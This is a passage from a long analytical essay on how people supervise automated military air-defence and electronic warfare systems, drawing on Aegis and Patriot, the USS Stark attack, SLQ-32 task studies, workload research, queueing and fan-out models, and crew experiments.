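The navy has since made the slower part of this cycle much faster. Retrieving and analysing a ship's data from an engagement took about 40 days when the Red Sea fighting began. By January 2025 it took 48 hours, plus a little more for final checks, according to Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, quoted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. Fabey reports in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* that the Carney's captain also credited specialists on shore with helping his crew adapt their use of Aegis. People can now correct a bad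 setting before the next attack, or at least the one after, but two days is still too slow to help a crew whose settings are wrong today.

### Two services, similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army ran Patriot with how the US Navy ran Aegis. They consider the two systems' automated capabilities very similar, and attribute much of the difference in how people used them to choices the services made.

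The army tended to rely on the machine. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that crews facing ballistic missiles have very little time to decide. Critics said its training drilled routines at the expense of judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the trust in the system, and crews learned to engage early and not to question it. The navy tended to rely on people. Several qualified sailors took part in identifying a track and could do the work by hand even with the automatic functions on. Their training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty.

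Neither Patriot's approach nor Aegis's prevented disasters. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military one descending. They conclude that organisations should give as much thought to managing people as to the technology.

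A system's mode alone doesn't determine how much checking takes place. The best evidence is that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which requires a person to approve an attack, and operators approved attacks on wrongly identified tracks. Hawley later wrote that a semi-automatic system with badly trained operators is in effect fully automatic.

But the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the organisation. A cruiser has far more people than a Patriot crew, so the navy could have several of them look at one track. The army preferred automatic mode partly because ballistic missiles leave little time, whoever is in charge. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed Patriot's displays and software as well as its operating philosophy and procedures. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in a note that later research on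 the Vincennes pointed to the design of the Aegis displays. The comparison also relies on only a handful of accidents, fifteen years apart, with no count of how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system tracked without harm.

The navy's manual is weaker evidence of caution than it first appears. Under the manual, officers who get no IFF reply are to send aircraft to look at the contact, but if time is short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule, written in advance, favours shooting just as much when a person applies it as when a computer does.

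Kahn and colleagues are right that training and procedure can make an approval step very useful or almost useless. But comparing two services with different crews facing different threats can't settle whether training and procedure matter "as much as the technology." A fairer test would put the same crews through the same simulated raids under each service's procedures.

### What the levels leave out

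Critics object that levels of automation describe what a machine may do but not how people work with it. Hawley made this kind of complaint about Patriot in 1994. Its semi-automatic mode kept operators involved by making them press a series of keys and switches in response to the computer's decisions. He saw little difference between that and writing routine entries in a logbook, which a person can do without thinking. An officer who checks a flight schedule before approving a launch and one who simply presses the key are both working at level 5.

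Parasuraman himself, writing with Riley in 1997, had argued that automation changes people's work instead of just removing part of it, often in ways that designers don't foresee. The four-stage scheme partly answers the objection, because designers using it are meant to consider workload, awareness, trust and skill before they choose a level. Designers also have to specify what the machine may do without approval, and "work well together" is too vague for that, so levels seem defensible as a description of permissions. Judging the quality of supervision also requires knowing what the operator can see besides the machine's answer, and how long they have to look at it.

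The stages also affect one another, so it is risky to set their levels separately. Suppose the software labels 10 of 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile, and an operator with an independent source of information catches 8 of the mistakes, leaving 2 aircraft in danger. An operator who relies on the software's label might catch only 1, leaving 9. Now suppose better software makes only 5 mistakes, but the first operator comes to trust it and catches just 1 of them. That leaves 4 aircraft in danger, twice as many as with the old software, although the approval step hasn't changed. The numbers are invented, but this result is possible whenever operators check less carefully as the machine becomes more reliable.

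Hawley describes a related effect in an experiment by Adelman and colleagues (1993), who gave people in a simulated air-defence task an expert system that directed their attention to the tracks its rules marked as most urgent. People using it let the machine handle more tracks and had more time to examine the urgent ones. But the help with analysis also changed which tracks they thought about, and they handled the less urgent ones, some of which still mattered, worse than people working without the aid.

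Defenders of the four-stage scheme can reply that it at least makes such effects easier to find than a single scale does, because it shows which later steps depend on an automated one. But the scheme can't predict how large the effects will be. Measuring them requires testing the crew and the machine together on raids that include mislabeled friendly aircraft.

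## What does an electronic warfare operator still decide?

An electronic warfare operator also works from labels that a computer has already assigned. The operator has less chance of redoing that work by hand than someone judging a radar echo, because no one can sort tens of thousands of mixed-up pulses a second without a machine.

### From pulses to a name

If fifty radars each send a thousand pulses a second, a warning receiver picks up 50,000 pulses a second. It records each pulse's arrival time, frequency, length, strength and direction, and then has to group the pulses that came from the same radar. It can separate many of them by direction and frequency, and most of the rest by timing.

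Suppose pulses arrive from one direction, on one frequency, at 0, 200, 900, 1,000, 1,600, 2,000, 2,300 and 3,000 microseconds. The gaps between successive pulses look random, but if the receiver subtracts each arrival time from every later one, a difference of 700 appears four times and a difference of 1,000 three times. (1,400 also appears three times, but only because it is twice 700.) There are probably two radars, one sending a pulse every 700 microseconds and the other every 1,000. Their pulses collided at 3,000, where the receiver recorded only one. More radars cause more collisions, and a radar that keeps changing its interval disrupts the pattern. The receiver may then show one radar as several, or fail to identify it.

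Next, the receiver looks for each radar in its threat library. Each entry has to cover a range of values, because two radars of the same model differ slightly and each can work in several modes. Suppose the receiver measures a frequency of 9.4 gigahertz and an interval of 1,000 microseconds. The library might list a missile radar at 9.2 to 9.5 gigahertz and 950 to 1,050 microseconds, and a ship's navigation radar at 9.3 to 9.5 gigahertz and 800 to 1,200 microseconds, so the measurement fits both. The library's writers can narrow the ranges, but then a missile radar slightly out of adjustment matches nothing and appears as unknown.

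The receiver also ranks the radars it detects. A search radar's beam sweeps past the ship every few seconds, so its pulses arrive in bursts. If the radar starts to track the ship, the beam stays on it and the pulses arrive in a steady stream, which operators call a lock-on. A lock-on ranks above a search, and a missile's own radar ranks higher still, because the missile is already on its way. The receiver displays the threats as symbols, sounds an alarm for the worst of them and, depending on its settings, proposes a response or starts one.

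### What the computer leaves open

When two library entries fit a signal, the operator may have information that the receiver lacks. If the ship's own radar shows something moving at 8 knots on the same bearing, the signal is more likely to come from a fishing boat's navigation radar than from a missile. An unknown signal is harder to identify. It could be a new enemy radar, an old one in a mode that nobody has recorded, a friendly radar missing from the library, or two radars that the receiver has mistaken for one. The operator has to decide how much time to spend on it while other signals wait.

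Someone also has to decide whether to transmit at all. A radar that is only searching may not have detected the ship, and jamming it would reveal that something is there. Some missiles can home on a jammer. Once a missile has locked on, the ship has much less to lose by transmitting.

Jamming can also harm friendly users, so US planners keep a list of restricted frequencies. Some, such as distress channels, may never be jammed, and others are protected while friendly forces need them. The list also includes enemy frequencies that intelligence staff are listening to, since jamming those would cut off the information. A computer can apply the list faster than a person can, but the operator still has to decide whether to break it, for instance when the only way to stop a missile would also block a helicopter's radio for half a minute.

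### Sixteen seconds to agree, fifty to disagree

The most detailed public account of this work concerns the AN/SLQ-32, a receiver carried by about 400 US Navy ships by the early 1990s. Some versions could only detect signals, but those on cruisers and carriers could also jam them. *Operator Task Analysis of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare System* (Dyess, 1992) describes the operator's job step by step, as part of a redesign project at Virginia Tech. Dyess interviewed operators, visited ships in Norfolk, and diagrammed everything an operator does to identify one new emitter.

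He took the time for each step from one of three sources. For hand movements he mostly used a factory-work standard, which allows 258 milliseconds for pressing a button. He took the other times from video of four operators doing the task in a simulation and from a laboratory test of pointing devices.

The console's round screen shows a signal's direction and type but not its distance, so the operator has to ask someone else for that. When a new symbol appears, the operator selects it, reads the computer's measurements, listens to the signal and looks at its shape on an oscilloscope. A separate analyser gives a more accurate pulse rate. If these checks agree with the computer's identification, the operator reports it. If they don't, the operator writes down five measurements, picks one of two printed books, searches it for emitters that fit, looks up the candidates one at a time, and enters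 a new identification.

The times on the diagram add up to about 16 seconds if the operator agrees with the computer and just over 50 if the operator disagrees. Both totals are probably too low, because the diagram allows only 0.3 seconds for writing down a frequency and gives no separate time to many of the decisions. An operator with half a minute has time to accept the computer's identification or doubt it, but not to work out the correct one.

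The books took up 63 percent of the operator's attention during this task. Operators needed them because the console's library held only a small part of what the Navy knew about the world's emitters. The console took up only 20 percent, and the analyser, the oscilloscope and the sound of the signal took up the rest. Dyess worried that an operator looking elsewhere would miss a warning on the screen.

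Most of the operators interviewed for the thesis said they rarely relied on automatic identification or automatic chaff launching, even though checking the computer's answers was tedious. They said they thought the computer made mistakes and preferred to do the work by hand. But interviews are weak evidence of what people do under attack. The thesis also doesn't report how often the computer was wrong, so it's impossible to tell whether the operators were too suspicious.

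Its experiments dealt with a smaller part of the problem. Ten people selected symbols more slowly with a joystick than with a mouse or trackball, but ships use a different type of joystick. In a second experiment, selecting an emitter on a crowded screen took an average of 6.7 seconds with the existing black-and-white display and 2.2 seconds with a colour display that showed distance and used more pictorial symbols. The 2.2-second figure looks too low, because the same display took 4.2 seconds with fewer emitters on it. Even if the figure is right, the colour display saves only 4 or 5 seconds, while using the books takes more than 30. Dyess's proposal to store the whole library on a hard disk, with software to search it, therefore looks more valuable than a better joystick.

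Miller (1993), in *User Interface Evaluation and Design of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare Console*, wrote that no research supported either the existing console design or its possible replacements. Another Virginia Tech dissertation, *Development of time and workload methodologies for Micro Saint models*, added operators' own ratings of mental workload, which movement times alone can't capture, to a simulation of the task.

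The Navy had already decided that a person should stay involved. At a congressional hearing a few years earlier, a member asked Admiral Rowden whether the systems had become too sophisticated for human involvement. He replied that automation was needed to shorten reaction times, "but there is no substitute for the judgment of a man". The hearing followed an attack in which the SLQ-32, its operators and the officer they reported to all failed to protect a ship.

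### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Thirty-seven sailors died. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released with many technical findings blacked out. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* compares the Navy investigation's unclassified findings with those of a congressional inquiry, which interviewed only enlisted sailors.

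The crew had known about the aircraft for an hour, because a US radar plane was tracking it. At 9:02 p.m. the ship's SLQ-32 picked up the Mirage's radar, which locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later a radar operator asked to send the aircraft a standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer answered, "No, wait". At 9:05 the aircraft turned towards the ship, but nobody in the combat information centre noticed.

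The Mirage fired its first missile at about 9:07 and the second about a minute later. Around the time of the second launch, the plane's radar locked on again, and one of the electronic warfare sailors got permission to go up on deck and arm the chaff launchers, which took him about 45 seconds. The first missile hit at 9:09 and the second followed 20 to 30 seconds later. According to the Department of the Navy, the ship "never fired a weapon nor employed a countermeasure".

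The receiver had detected the aircraft's radar, and the operator had passed this on. Dyess, who misdates the attack by a year, adds that the operator put the signal on a loudspeaker so that everyone in the room could hear it change when the radar locked on. But no one received a warning of the missiles themselves. An Exocet has its own small radar, which the pilot can set to switch on about 2, 4 or 6 miles from the target. At 300 metres a second, the missile would then reach the ship in 12 to 37 seconds, assuming the miles are nautical.

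The SLQ-32's library included the Exocet, so the console should have shown a symbol and sounded an alarm. But the main operator had switched off the audible alarm. He said too many signals set it off, and that dealing with each alarm distracted him from analysing other signals. Neither he nor the second operator saw a missile symbol.

Dyess reports that the Navy concluded the receiver had worked and the operator had missed the symbol while busy talking to his own officer and to another ship. The U.S. Naval Institute was less sure. Electronic warfare specialists insisted that a missile symbol is very hard to mistake, and the library may have been flawed or out of date, a problem the Navy had admitted. The alarm could have stayed silent even with the sound on if the library was wrong, but otherwise the operator had switched off the only warning that could reach him while he was looking at something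 else. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

A working alarm might not have saved the ship from the first missile. It could have sounded at most about 37 seconds before impact, and the chaff launchers were ready only seconds before the missile hit. But the alarm might have given the crew a chance to use chaff against the second missile.

The crew had lost more time earlier. Seven minutes passed between the first lock-on and the first hit, and arming the chaff launchers took less than one. The tactical action officer expected the Mirage to fly past, which was a reasonable first guess because Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months. US controllers called them "strike support". But arming the launchers would have harmed nobody if he was right. Three days before, the destroyer Coontz had asked an approaching Iraqi Mirage to identify itself at 39 miles, turned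 to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed its chaff. The Coontz's crew faced an easier case, since that aircraft never turned towards the ship, but they could take these precautions without knowing what the pilot intended.

Sharp's report blamed the ship's command. As quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, it found that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". That may overstate what the system could do, because in trials three days before the attack, sensors like the Stark's sometimes lost track of simulated Exocets. The report's case is much stronger on the crew's readiness. The sailor who ran one of the fire-control radars and the close-in gun had left the room, and the weapons control officer's seat was empty until the last two minutes.

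### Four seats to two

On the Stark, two sailors shared the electronic warfare work and both missed the missiles, though the receiver may not have displayed them. The US Navy has since replaced the four-seat Prowler aircraft with the two-seat Growler, cutting the number of electronic warfare officers on board from three to one. One of the Prowler's three sat in front and also helped with navigation and radios. The Growler's computers do more of the detecting, identifying and jamming.

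It is hard to tell from this whether automation can replace operators. More of the public workload evidence concerns the older aircraft. *Implementing operator-centric cockpit design in the EA-6B ICAP III aircraft*, a thesis by a former Prowler officer, describes crews overloaded with information even with four people on board. The Navy had spent thirty years adding capabilities while the controls changed little. The thesis relies on published work, military standards and the author's own experience, so it is better evidence that overload was a problem than of how bad it was. If the controls caused much of the load, better ones could have let the Navy remove a seat without automating any judgment.

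Suppose three officers can each check one emitter a minute, and three new emitters appear every minute. One officer with the same tools can keep up only if software deals with two of the three without help. But the software will handle the easy ones and leave the officer with the hard one. If that one takes two minutes to check, the officer has twice as much work as time, even though the software has dealt with two-thirds of the signals.

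Some work also moves out of the aircraft. Planners can load a library and assign jammers to targets before take-off, and analysts can study the recordings afterwards. The Growler's years of service show that two people can fly the missions the Navy gives them, but not that they notice as much as four did. To test that, researchers would have to give two-person and four-person crews the same simulated signals and count what each crew missed.

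### Keeping the library current

A crew of any size depends on the people who maintain the library. If an enemy changes a radar's frequencies, every receiver that still holds the old entry can misidentify the radar until someone records the new signal, works out what it is, writes a new entry and sends it to the aircraft. The US Air Force used to allow days for this. Its 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, set up in 2021, wants to do it within three hours, a goal its commander, Colonel Josh Koslov, once called a "moonshot".

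In June 2024, Koslov said that more than half of the 70 systems his wing works on could already be updated in three hours or less (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). He was describing equipment in service, but he is also the officer responsible for the goal, and the article doesn't explain when the three hours begin and end. Koslov also said the wing needed resources to process wartime volumes of data and get the results back to the field. Some systems can receive an update remotely, while others need someone to plug something in. If the three hours cover only the work at the wing's base in Florida, a squadron in the Pacific could wait much longer.

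Speed also leaves less time for checking. An entry that wrongly identifies a friendly radar as hostile would spread through the force as quickly as a correct one. Koslov wants to process the data centrally so that a new capability reaches everyone at once. That would make a mistake easier to correct but would also put it in more aircraft.

Even a perfect update that arrives in three hours can't help the first crew to encounter a new signal, because they will probably have landed or been shot down by then.

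### Signals the library has never held

Some designers want the jammer to choose its own response to unknown signals. When the receiver picks one up, the system finds the known signals most like it and tries a technique that has worked on those, perhaps noise on the same frequency or a stream of false echoes. If the radar then stops tracking and goes back to searching, the system keeps the technique. Otherwise it tries another. Each attempt might take a fraction of a second.

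DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding work on jammers that learn in flight in the early 2010s, through a programme called Adaptive Radar Countermeasures. A research programme's goals are poor evidence of what aircraft carry today, and armed forces have good reason to keep the details secret. Readers of announcements can also easily confuse these jammers with fast library updates, since both are meant to counter new threats quickly. With a library update, people still choose the response before an aircraft uses it.

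Any automatic jammer responds too fast for an operator to approve each response, so people have to set its limits beforehand. If the jammer learns, those limits also have to work for signals nobody has seen before. An officer might allow automatic jamming only between 8 and 10 gigahertz, only towards the north, and for no more than 20 seconds at a time. The system can measure frequency, direction and time without identifying the emitter, so it can keep to those limits even when the signal is new.

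A rule such as "never jam a friendly radar" is much weaker when a signal is unknown, because the system can obey it only if it recognises the radar as friendly. The rule would not stop the system from jamming a friendly ship to the north with a newly fitted radar. The measurable limits also have a drawback, because they forbid jamming even a real missile radar at 10.5 gigahertz.

It's also difficult for the system to tell whether it has succeeded. A radar may go back to searching because the jamming worked, because its crew no longer need the lock, or because they want to trick the jammer into repeating a useless technique. The Mirage's radar locked on to the Stark twice and let go within seconds each time, although nobody was jamming it. By the second time, at least one missile was already in the air. If a learning jammer had been transmitting then, it could have recorded the lost lock as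 a success just before the ship was hit.

Someone therefore has to review what the system learned, using a record of what it received, what it transmitted and why it counted each attempt as a success or a failure. If the system keeps its lessons between flights, a false one will carry over to the next crew, and two aircraft built identically may soon respond differently to the same radar. The reviewer can erase a lesson, keep it in that aircraft or copy it to the others. Until the review is finished, the squadron could start every flight from the last library a person approved, but the next crew would then lose the correct lessons as well as the false ones.

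## How many contacts can one operator oversee?

The number of contacts one operator can oversee depends on how much work each takes, how often they arrive and how long each can wait. New contacts keep arriving while the operator is still checking old ones, whereas a squadron can wait until the aircraft lands to review what a jammer learned. Having too few contacts also causes trouble, because people who watch for hours with nothing to do start to miss things.

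### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand a task makes on an operator's limited attention. In *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017) divide mental workload into perceiving, processing information and responding. For a radar operator, that means noticing a new symbol, working out whether the aircraft is friendly and pressing the right keys. The same contact can demand more of one operator than another, because workload also depends on skill, equipment and what else is going on.

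Researchers measure workload in three ways, and each can mislead. One is to measure performance, often by adding a small second task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. If the operator responds to the light more slowly as contacts build up, the main task is probably taking more of their attention. But responding to the light is also extra work, and only some operators will neglect it to protect the main task.

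Researchers can also measure workload by asking operators about it. The most widely used questionnaire is probably the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of these six items and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. The score is the average of the six ratings, weighted by how often the person picked each item. Someone who rates time pressure at 90 and picks it in all five of its pairs gets 90 × 5/15 = 30 points from that item. People usually give the ratings after the task, and an operator who never noticed a missile may honestly report a low workload.

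The third is to record bodily signs such as heart rate, pupil size or brain activity. These can be measured continuously, which matters to designers who want automation to take over tasks as the load rises. But Cummings and colleagues warn that the readings are very noisy and differ greatly from person to person. A racing heart may also be caused by fear during an attack rather than by overload.

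They also describe performance as an inverted U, poor when workload is very low or very high and best somewhere in between. The curve is adapted from a 1908 study by Yerkes and Dodson, who gave mice electric shocks of different strengths while they learned to tell two boxes apart. It is a reasonable reminder to avoid both extremes, but a commander can't use it to find the peak for a particular crew. Hooey and colleagues say that objectively defining the boundaries of underload and overload is still a challenge.

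### Long quiet watches

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft searched for submarines on patrols lasting hours, and sometimes missed echoes on the screen. The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a watch should be. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the person had to press a key.

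People missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours. A test on a simulated radar screen gave similar results. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest maintained their early performance, and a telephone call urging people to do better helped for a while. The success of rest and encouragement suggests that people's eyes were not the main problem. Later researchers found that much of the decline can come from expectation. As people learn that signals are rare, they require stronger evidence before they respond, which is like raising the threshold on a receiver.

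Mackworth's clock was harder to monitor than a real watch in that the double jump was faint and brief, whereas an aircraft's track stays on the screen. It was easier in that his watchers had something to report every two or three minutes, while an air-defence crew may wait months for a hostile aircraft. In later laboratory work with computer-drawn symbols, people rarely missed the critical symbol even over three hours, although by the end they took about a second longer to respond. That delay hardly matters when an operator has a minute to decide, but it takes up a tenth of a ten-second window.

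An alarm works as well in the fourth hour of a watch as in the first, but only for events that the computer can detect. A friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile sets off the same alarm as a real enemy. Alarms also have to be rare enough that operators leave them on. The operator on the Stark had silenced his because too many signals triggered it.

### When contacts form a queue

Overload can be modelled as a queue. Suppose one operator checks contacts in the order they arrive, and each check takes 20 seconds on average, or three a minute. The operator can fall behind even when arrivals average fewer than three a minute, because contacts arrive irregularly. Several may arrive during one long check and then none for a while, and the operator can't use the idle time to check contacts that haven't arrived yet.

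If arrivals and checks both vary at random in the way described below, the chance that a contact takes longer than t minutes to clear, including its wait, is

P(T > t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

where λ is the number of arrivals a minute and μ the number of checks the operator can finish in a minute, here 3. The average time to clear a contact is 1/(μ − λ) minutes.

| Arrivals a minute | Share of time operator is busy | Average time to clear | Chance of taking over a minute |
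|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30 s | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 60 s | 37% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 200 s | 74% |

Raising the arrival rate by about a third, from 2 contacts a minute to 2.7, more than triples the average time to clear a contact. At 2.7, three-quarters of the contacts would take longer to clear than the one-minute window in the earlier missile example, even though keeping the operator busy 90 percent of the time might look efficient. At 3 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

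The formula assumes that the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of the checks both follow exponential distributions, in which short values are common and long ones occasional. Real checks probably vary less, since even the easiest takes a few seconds. If every check took exactly 20 seconds, the average time at 2.7 arrivals a minute would fall from 200 seconds to 110. Shortening difficult checks, for example by giving the operator a quick way to ask about a flight schedule, can therefore help more than its effect on the average check length would suggest.

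The table also assumes that traffic continues indefinitely at the same rate. At 2.7 arrivals a minute, it would take an hour or more for an operator who starts with an empty screen to build up a backlog close to the table's figures. Attackers, however, try to arrive together. If eight contacts appear at once and each takes 20 seconds, the operator clears the third after a minute and the eighth after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. With a decision window of a minute, five of the eight checks come too late, even if no other contacts appear.

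Checking contacts in order of arrival is a poor way to defend a ship. If one contact in ten is urgent, and the operator recognises it at a glance and interrupts other work to check it, the chance that an urgent contact takes more than a minute falls from 74 percent to under 7 percent at 2.7 arrivals a minute. The average time for ordinary contacts rises only from 200 seconds to 220.

But triage takes time. If the operator needs 3 seconds to sort each contact before checking it, the work per contact rises to 23 seconds. At 2.7 arrivals a minute, contacts then arrive faster than the operator can handle them, and the backlog of ordinary contacts grows without limit. Software can do the sorting instead, but an urgent contact that it marks as ordinary would wait with the others for more than three and a half minutes.

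*Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* describes a test of software that continually rated the threat from each aircraft in a simulated naval air-defence task and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The 27 participants, all experienced US Navy users, distrusted the ratings and spot-checked them, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. That is encouraging, because dimming could easily have led them to ignore threats that the software underrated. But spot checks use up some of the time that the software saves, and they may be the first thing crews give up when a raid gets heavy.

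### How many tracks can one person keep?

The queue treats a contact as finished after one check. In practice, the operator has to return to a track, because an aircraft that was flying past may turn towards the ship, as the Mirage did. Robotics researchers have a formula for a similar problem, the number of vehicles that one person can control. They call it fan-out:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can be left alone before it needs attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then spends on it. If drones can each fly themselves for 10 minutes and then need 1 minute of instructions, the fan-out is 11, because the operator can instruct ten others while one flies.

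This works only if the vehicles take turns perfectly. When two need help at once, one has to wait, and a vehicle may also wait because the operator has lost track of it and doesn't notice that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits an average of one minute for the operator, the fan-out falls from 11 to 6. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, including waiting time lowered the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67 percent. Even in a highly automated system working under management by exception, where vehicles should rarely have to wait, the prediction fell by 36 percent because operators did not notice when a vehicle needed attention.

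The correction treats waiting as though it used up the operator's time, but an operator could keep accepting drones and let them all circle. The formula is better understood as a penalty for poor service than as a strict time budget. Waiting time also grows with the number of vehicles, so designers have to measure or simulate it before using the formula.

The same arithmetic gives small numbers for radar tracks. If a check takes 20 seconds and the operator can safely ignore a track for 100 seconds afterwards, one person can keep up with six tracks, or three or four if each waits 20 seconds for its turn. The comparison with drones also understates the danger of neglect, because a missile keeps approaching while the operator is busy with other tracks, whereas a neglected drone usually just wastes time.

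Experiments with less demanding vehicles have found higher limits. In a simulation by Cummings and Guerlain, people redirected cruise missiles to new targets. They did much worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every two minutes or every four. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, compare this with air traffic control studies that put the limit at about 17 aircraft. The agreement is only modest evidence, because Cummings and Guerlain tested just three numbers, so their limit could be anywhere from just over 12 to 16, and because the missiles and aircraft largely flew themselves. Chen and colleagues add that the limit tends to be lower when each vehicle needs more manual work. They also note that people short of time often picked a missile that was good enough instead of the best one, so part of the capacity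 came from accepting poorer choices.

### Watching for jamming while tracking

The queue and the fan-out formula share a more doubtful assumption, that each check stays just as quick and accurate no matter how many other contacts the operator has in mind. *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks* (Fox, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of something close to this assumption at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Few other public experiments combine radar tracking with electronic attack.

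The 29 participants came from a university and a standing panel of volunteers, and the researchers did not select them for experience as operators. They watched a screen with 2, 4 or 6 hostile tracks, shown as large red circles. In half the conditions, the screen also showed hundreds of friendly tracks, which were smaller, slower, and pink or magenta. In the tracking task, participants pressed a button whenever hostiles entered a quarter of the screen that had no hostiles, or the last hostile left a quarter. In the detection task, one hostile vanished for 1 to 4 seconds once in each 30-second period, as if an enemy had jammed the radar. Participants pressed a foot pedal when it disappeared and again when it came back.

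Detection was correct 96.5 percent of the time with 2 hostiles, 89.5 percent with 4 and 78.3 percent with 6. Adding the tracking task slowed the average response from 702 to 1,080 milliseconds but did not reduce accuracy, which was 88 percent for detection alone and 89.5 percent for the two tasks together.

The drop from 96.5 to 78.3 percent can't be attributed to the hostiles alone, because the number of friendlies rose with them, from 498 to 696 to 994. Detection averaged 96.3 percent on screens without friendlies and 79.7 percent on screens with them. If every condition counts equally, detection on the screens without friendlies fell by at most about 11 points between 2 and 6 hostiles. On the screens with friendlies, it must then have fallen by at least 25 points, to 68 percent or lower with 6 hostiles and 994 friendlies. Most of the drop therefore came from the screens with friendlies.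 The experiment didn't test 6 hostiles among 498 friendlies, so it can't show whether that would have been much easier.

Fox and colleagues nevertheless conclude that friendlies had no practical effect on detection when people did that task alone. They base this on an efficiency measure built from response times. That measure may poorly reflect disappearances that people missed altogether, and missing a missile matters far more to a ship's crew than responding slowly.

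The order of the conditions was also fixed. Everyone did tracking in the first session, detection in the second and both in the third, so they had the most practice when they combined the tasks. Practice may explain why accuracy held up. It would normally make people faster, so the extra 0.4 seconds probably understates how much the second task slowed them. Within each session, the screens with friendlies always came last, after about 40 minutes of work, so fatigue could account for some of the errors on them.

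Participants said that when they had both tasks, they watched groups of hostiles instead of following each one. Watching groups is a sensible way to keep track of which quarter the hostiles are in, but it makes a missing one easy to overlook. In real operations, too, one task can probably change how people watch the screen for another. The percentages probably don't carry over to real consoles, because real jamming may fill the screen with noise or false targets, and the participants never had to decide which contacts were hostile, since these were marked by colour.

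### Two kinds of crew under load

In a real crew, several people share such decisions. In 1975, the US Army timed crews in a prototype of the AN/TSQ-73, a van from which a battalion directs several missile units. One operator identified aircraft and another assigned a missile unit to each hostile one. Jorgensen and Strub (1979), in *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment (TEWA) in the AN/TSQ-73*, wanted to find the point at which the crew should hand over to automatic assignment. The van's computer recorded every switch the operators pressed during simulated raids.

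On average, the crews took 208 seconds to identify a hostile aircraft and assign a unit to it. That is more than twice as long as the slow missile in the earlier example takes to fly from the horizon to the ship. Even recognising a friendly aircraft took 57 seconds, and much of that time must have been waiting, because the operator only had to select the track and press the keys that revealed its identity.

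Identification took about 2 seconds longer for each extra aircraft in the raid. Weapon assignment was already slowing sharply at 8 aircraft, which Jorgensen and Strub took as the sign of overload. Assignment time rose to 176 seconds per aircraft in raids of 16, then fell to about 100 seconds in larger raids.

A queue explains the rise but not the drop. Jorgensen and Strub suggest that the operators switched to a faster method and took less care to choose the best unit for each target. Another, simpler reason may be that the averages include only aircraft that the crew finished dealing with, so any that flew through the defences without an assignment were left out. Crews completed about 70 percent of assignments in small and medium raids, but only 49 percent in raids of 25 or more. If the aircraft they never reached were the ones that had waited longest, leaving them out would improve the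 average even though the defence was failing.

Assignment also took less time when the officer sat at the weapons console and entered decisions directly (92 seconds) than when the officer stood behind an operator and gave spoken orders (131 seconds). Removing the spoken order could well save that much time under pressure. But each night of the experiment used a different combination of seating and number of missile units, and the crews worked from ten in the evening to six in the morning. Over the six nights they got faster at identification but slower at assignment, perhaps from fatigue, so some of the 39-second difference may be due to the night on which each arrangement was tested. The figure of eight aircraft is also rough. It comes from one console in 1975 and would be a poor choice for the point at which automation takes over in a modern system.

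Experiments at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, had produced a much more hopeful result two decades earlier. In 1951, the psychologists John Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman and the mathematician Allen Newell built a copy of an air-defence radar station in the back room of a billiard hall in Santa Monica. They imitated radar by printing aircraft positions on a roll of paper that moved forward every 30 seconds (Baum, 1981, *The System Builders*). A typical exercise involved about 800 flights.

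The first crew, in June 1952, had 28 college students. According to Baum, they coped no matter how difficult the researchers made the problem, and outperformed the professionals the researchers had watched in the field. Later Air Force crews improved even more. When one officer broke his leg stepping off a platform during an attack, the crew kept working so smoothly that the researchers didn't notice for ten minutes.

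*The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, the researchers' own account from 1959, attributes the performance of the four crews they studied to people in an organisation learning to use its resources better. The crews were not given faster equipment. They practised often, as a whole team, against raids that grew gradually harder, and afterwards they reviewed the results together without criticising individuals. Much of what they learned was a form of triage, in which they spent less effort on traffic that was unlikely to be hostile. In terms of the queue, practice reduced both the number of contacts that needed a full check and the time each check took.

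This account is weaker evidence than it appears, because Baum was writing the history of the company that grew out of these experiments and sold the training, and the students were never compared with the professionals under controlled conditions. A crew of 28 can also move people to wherever work is piling up, which a Patriot crew of three can't do. A crew facing the bombers of 1952 also had minutes to correct a mistake.

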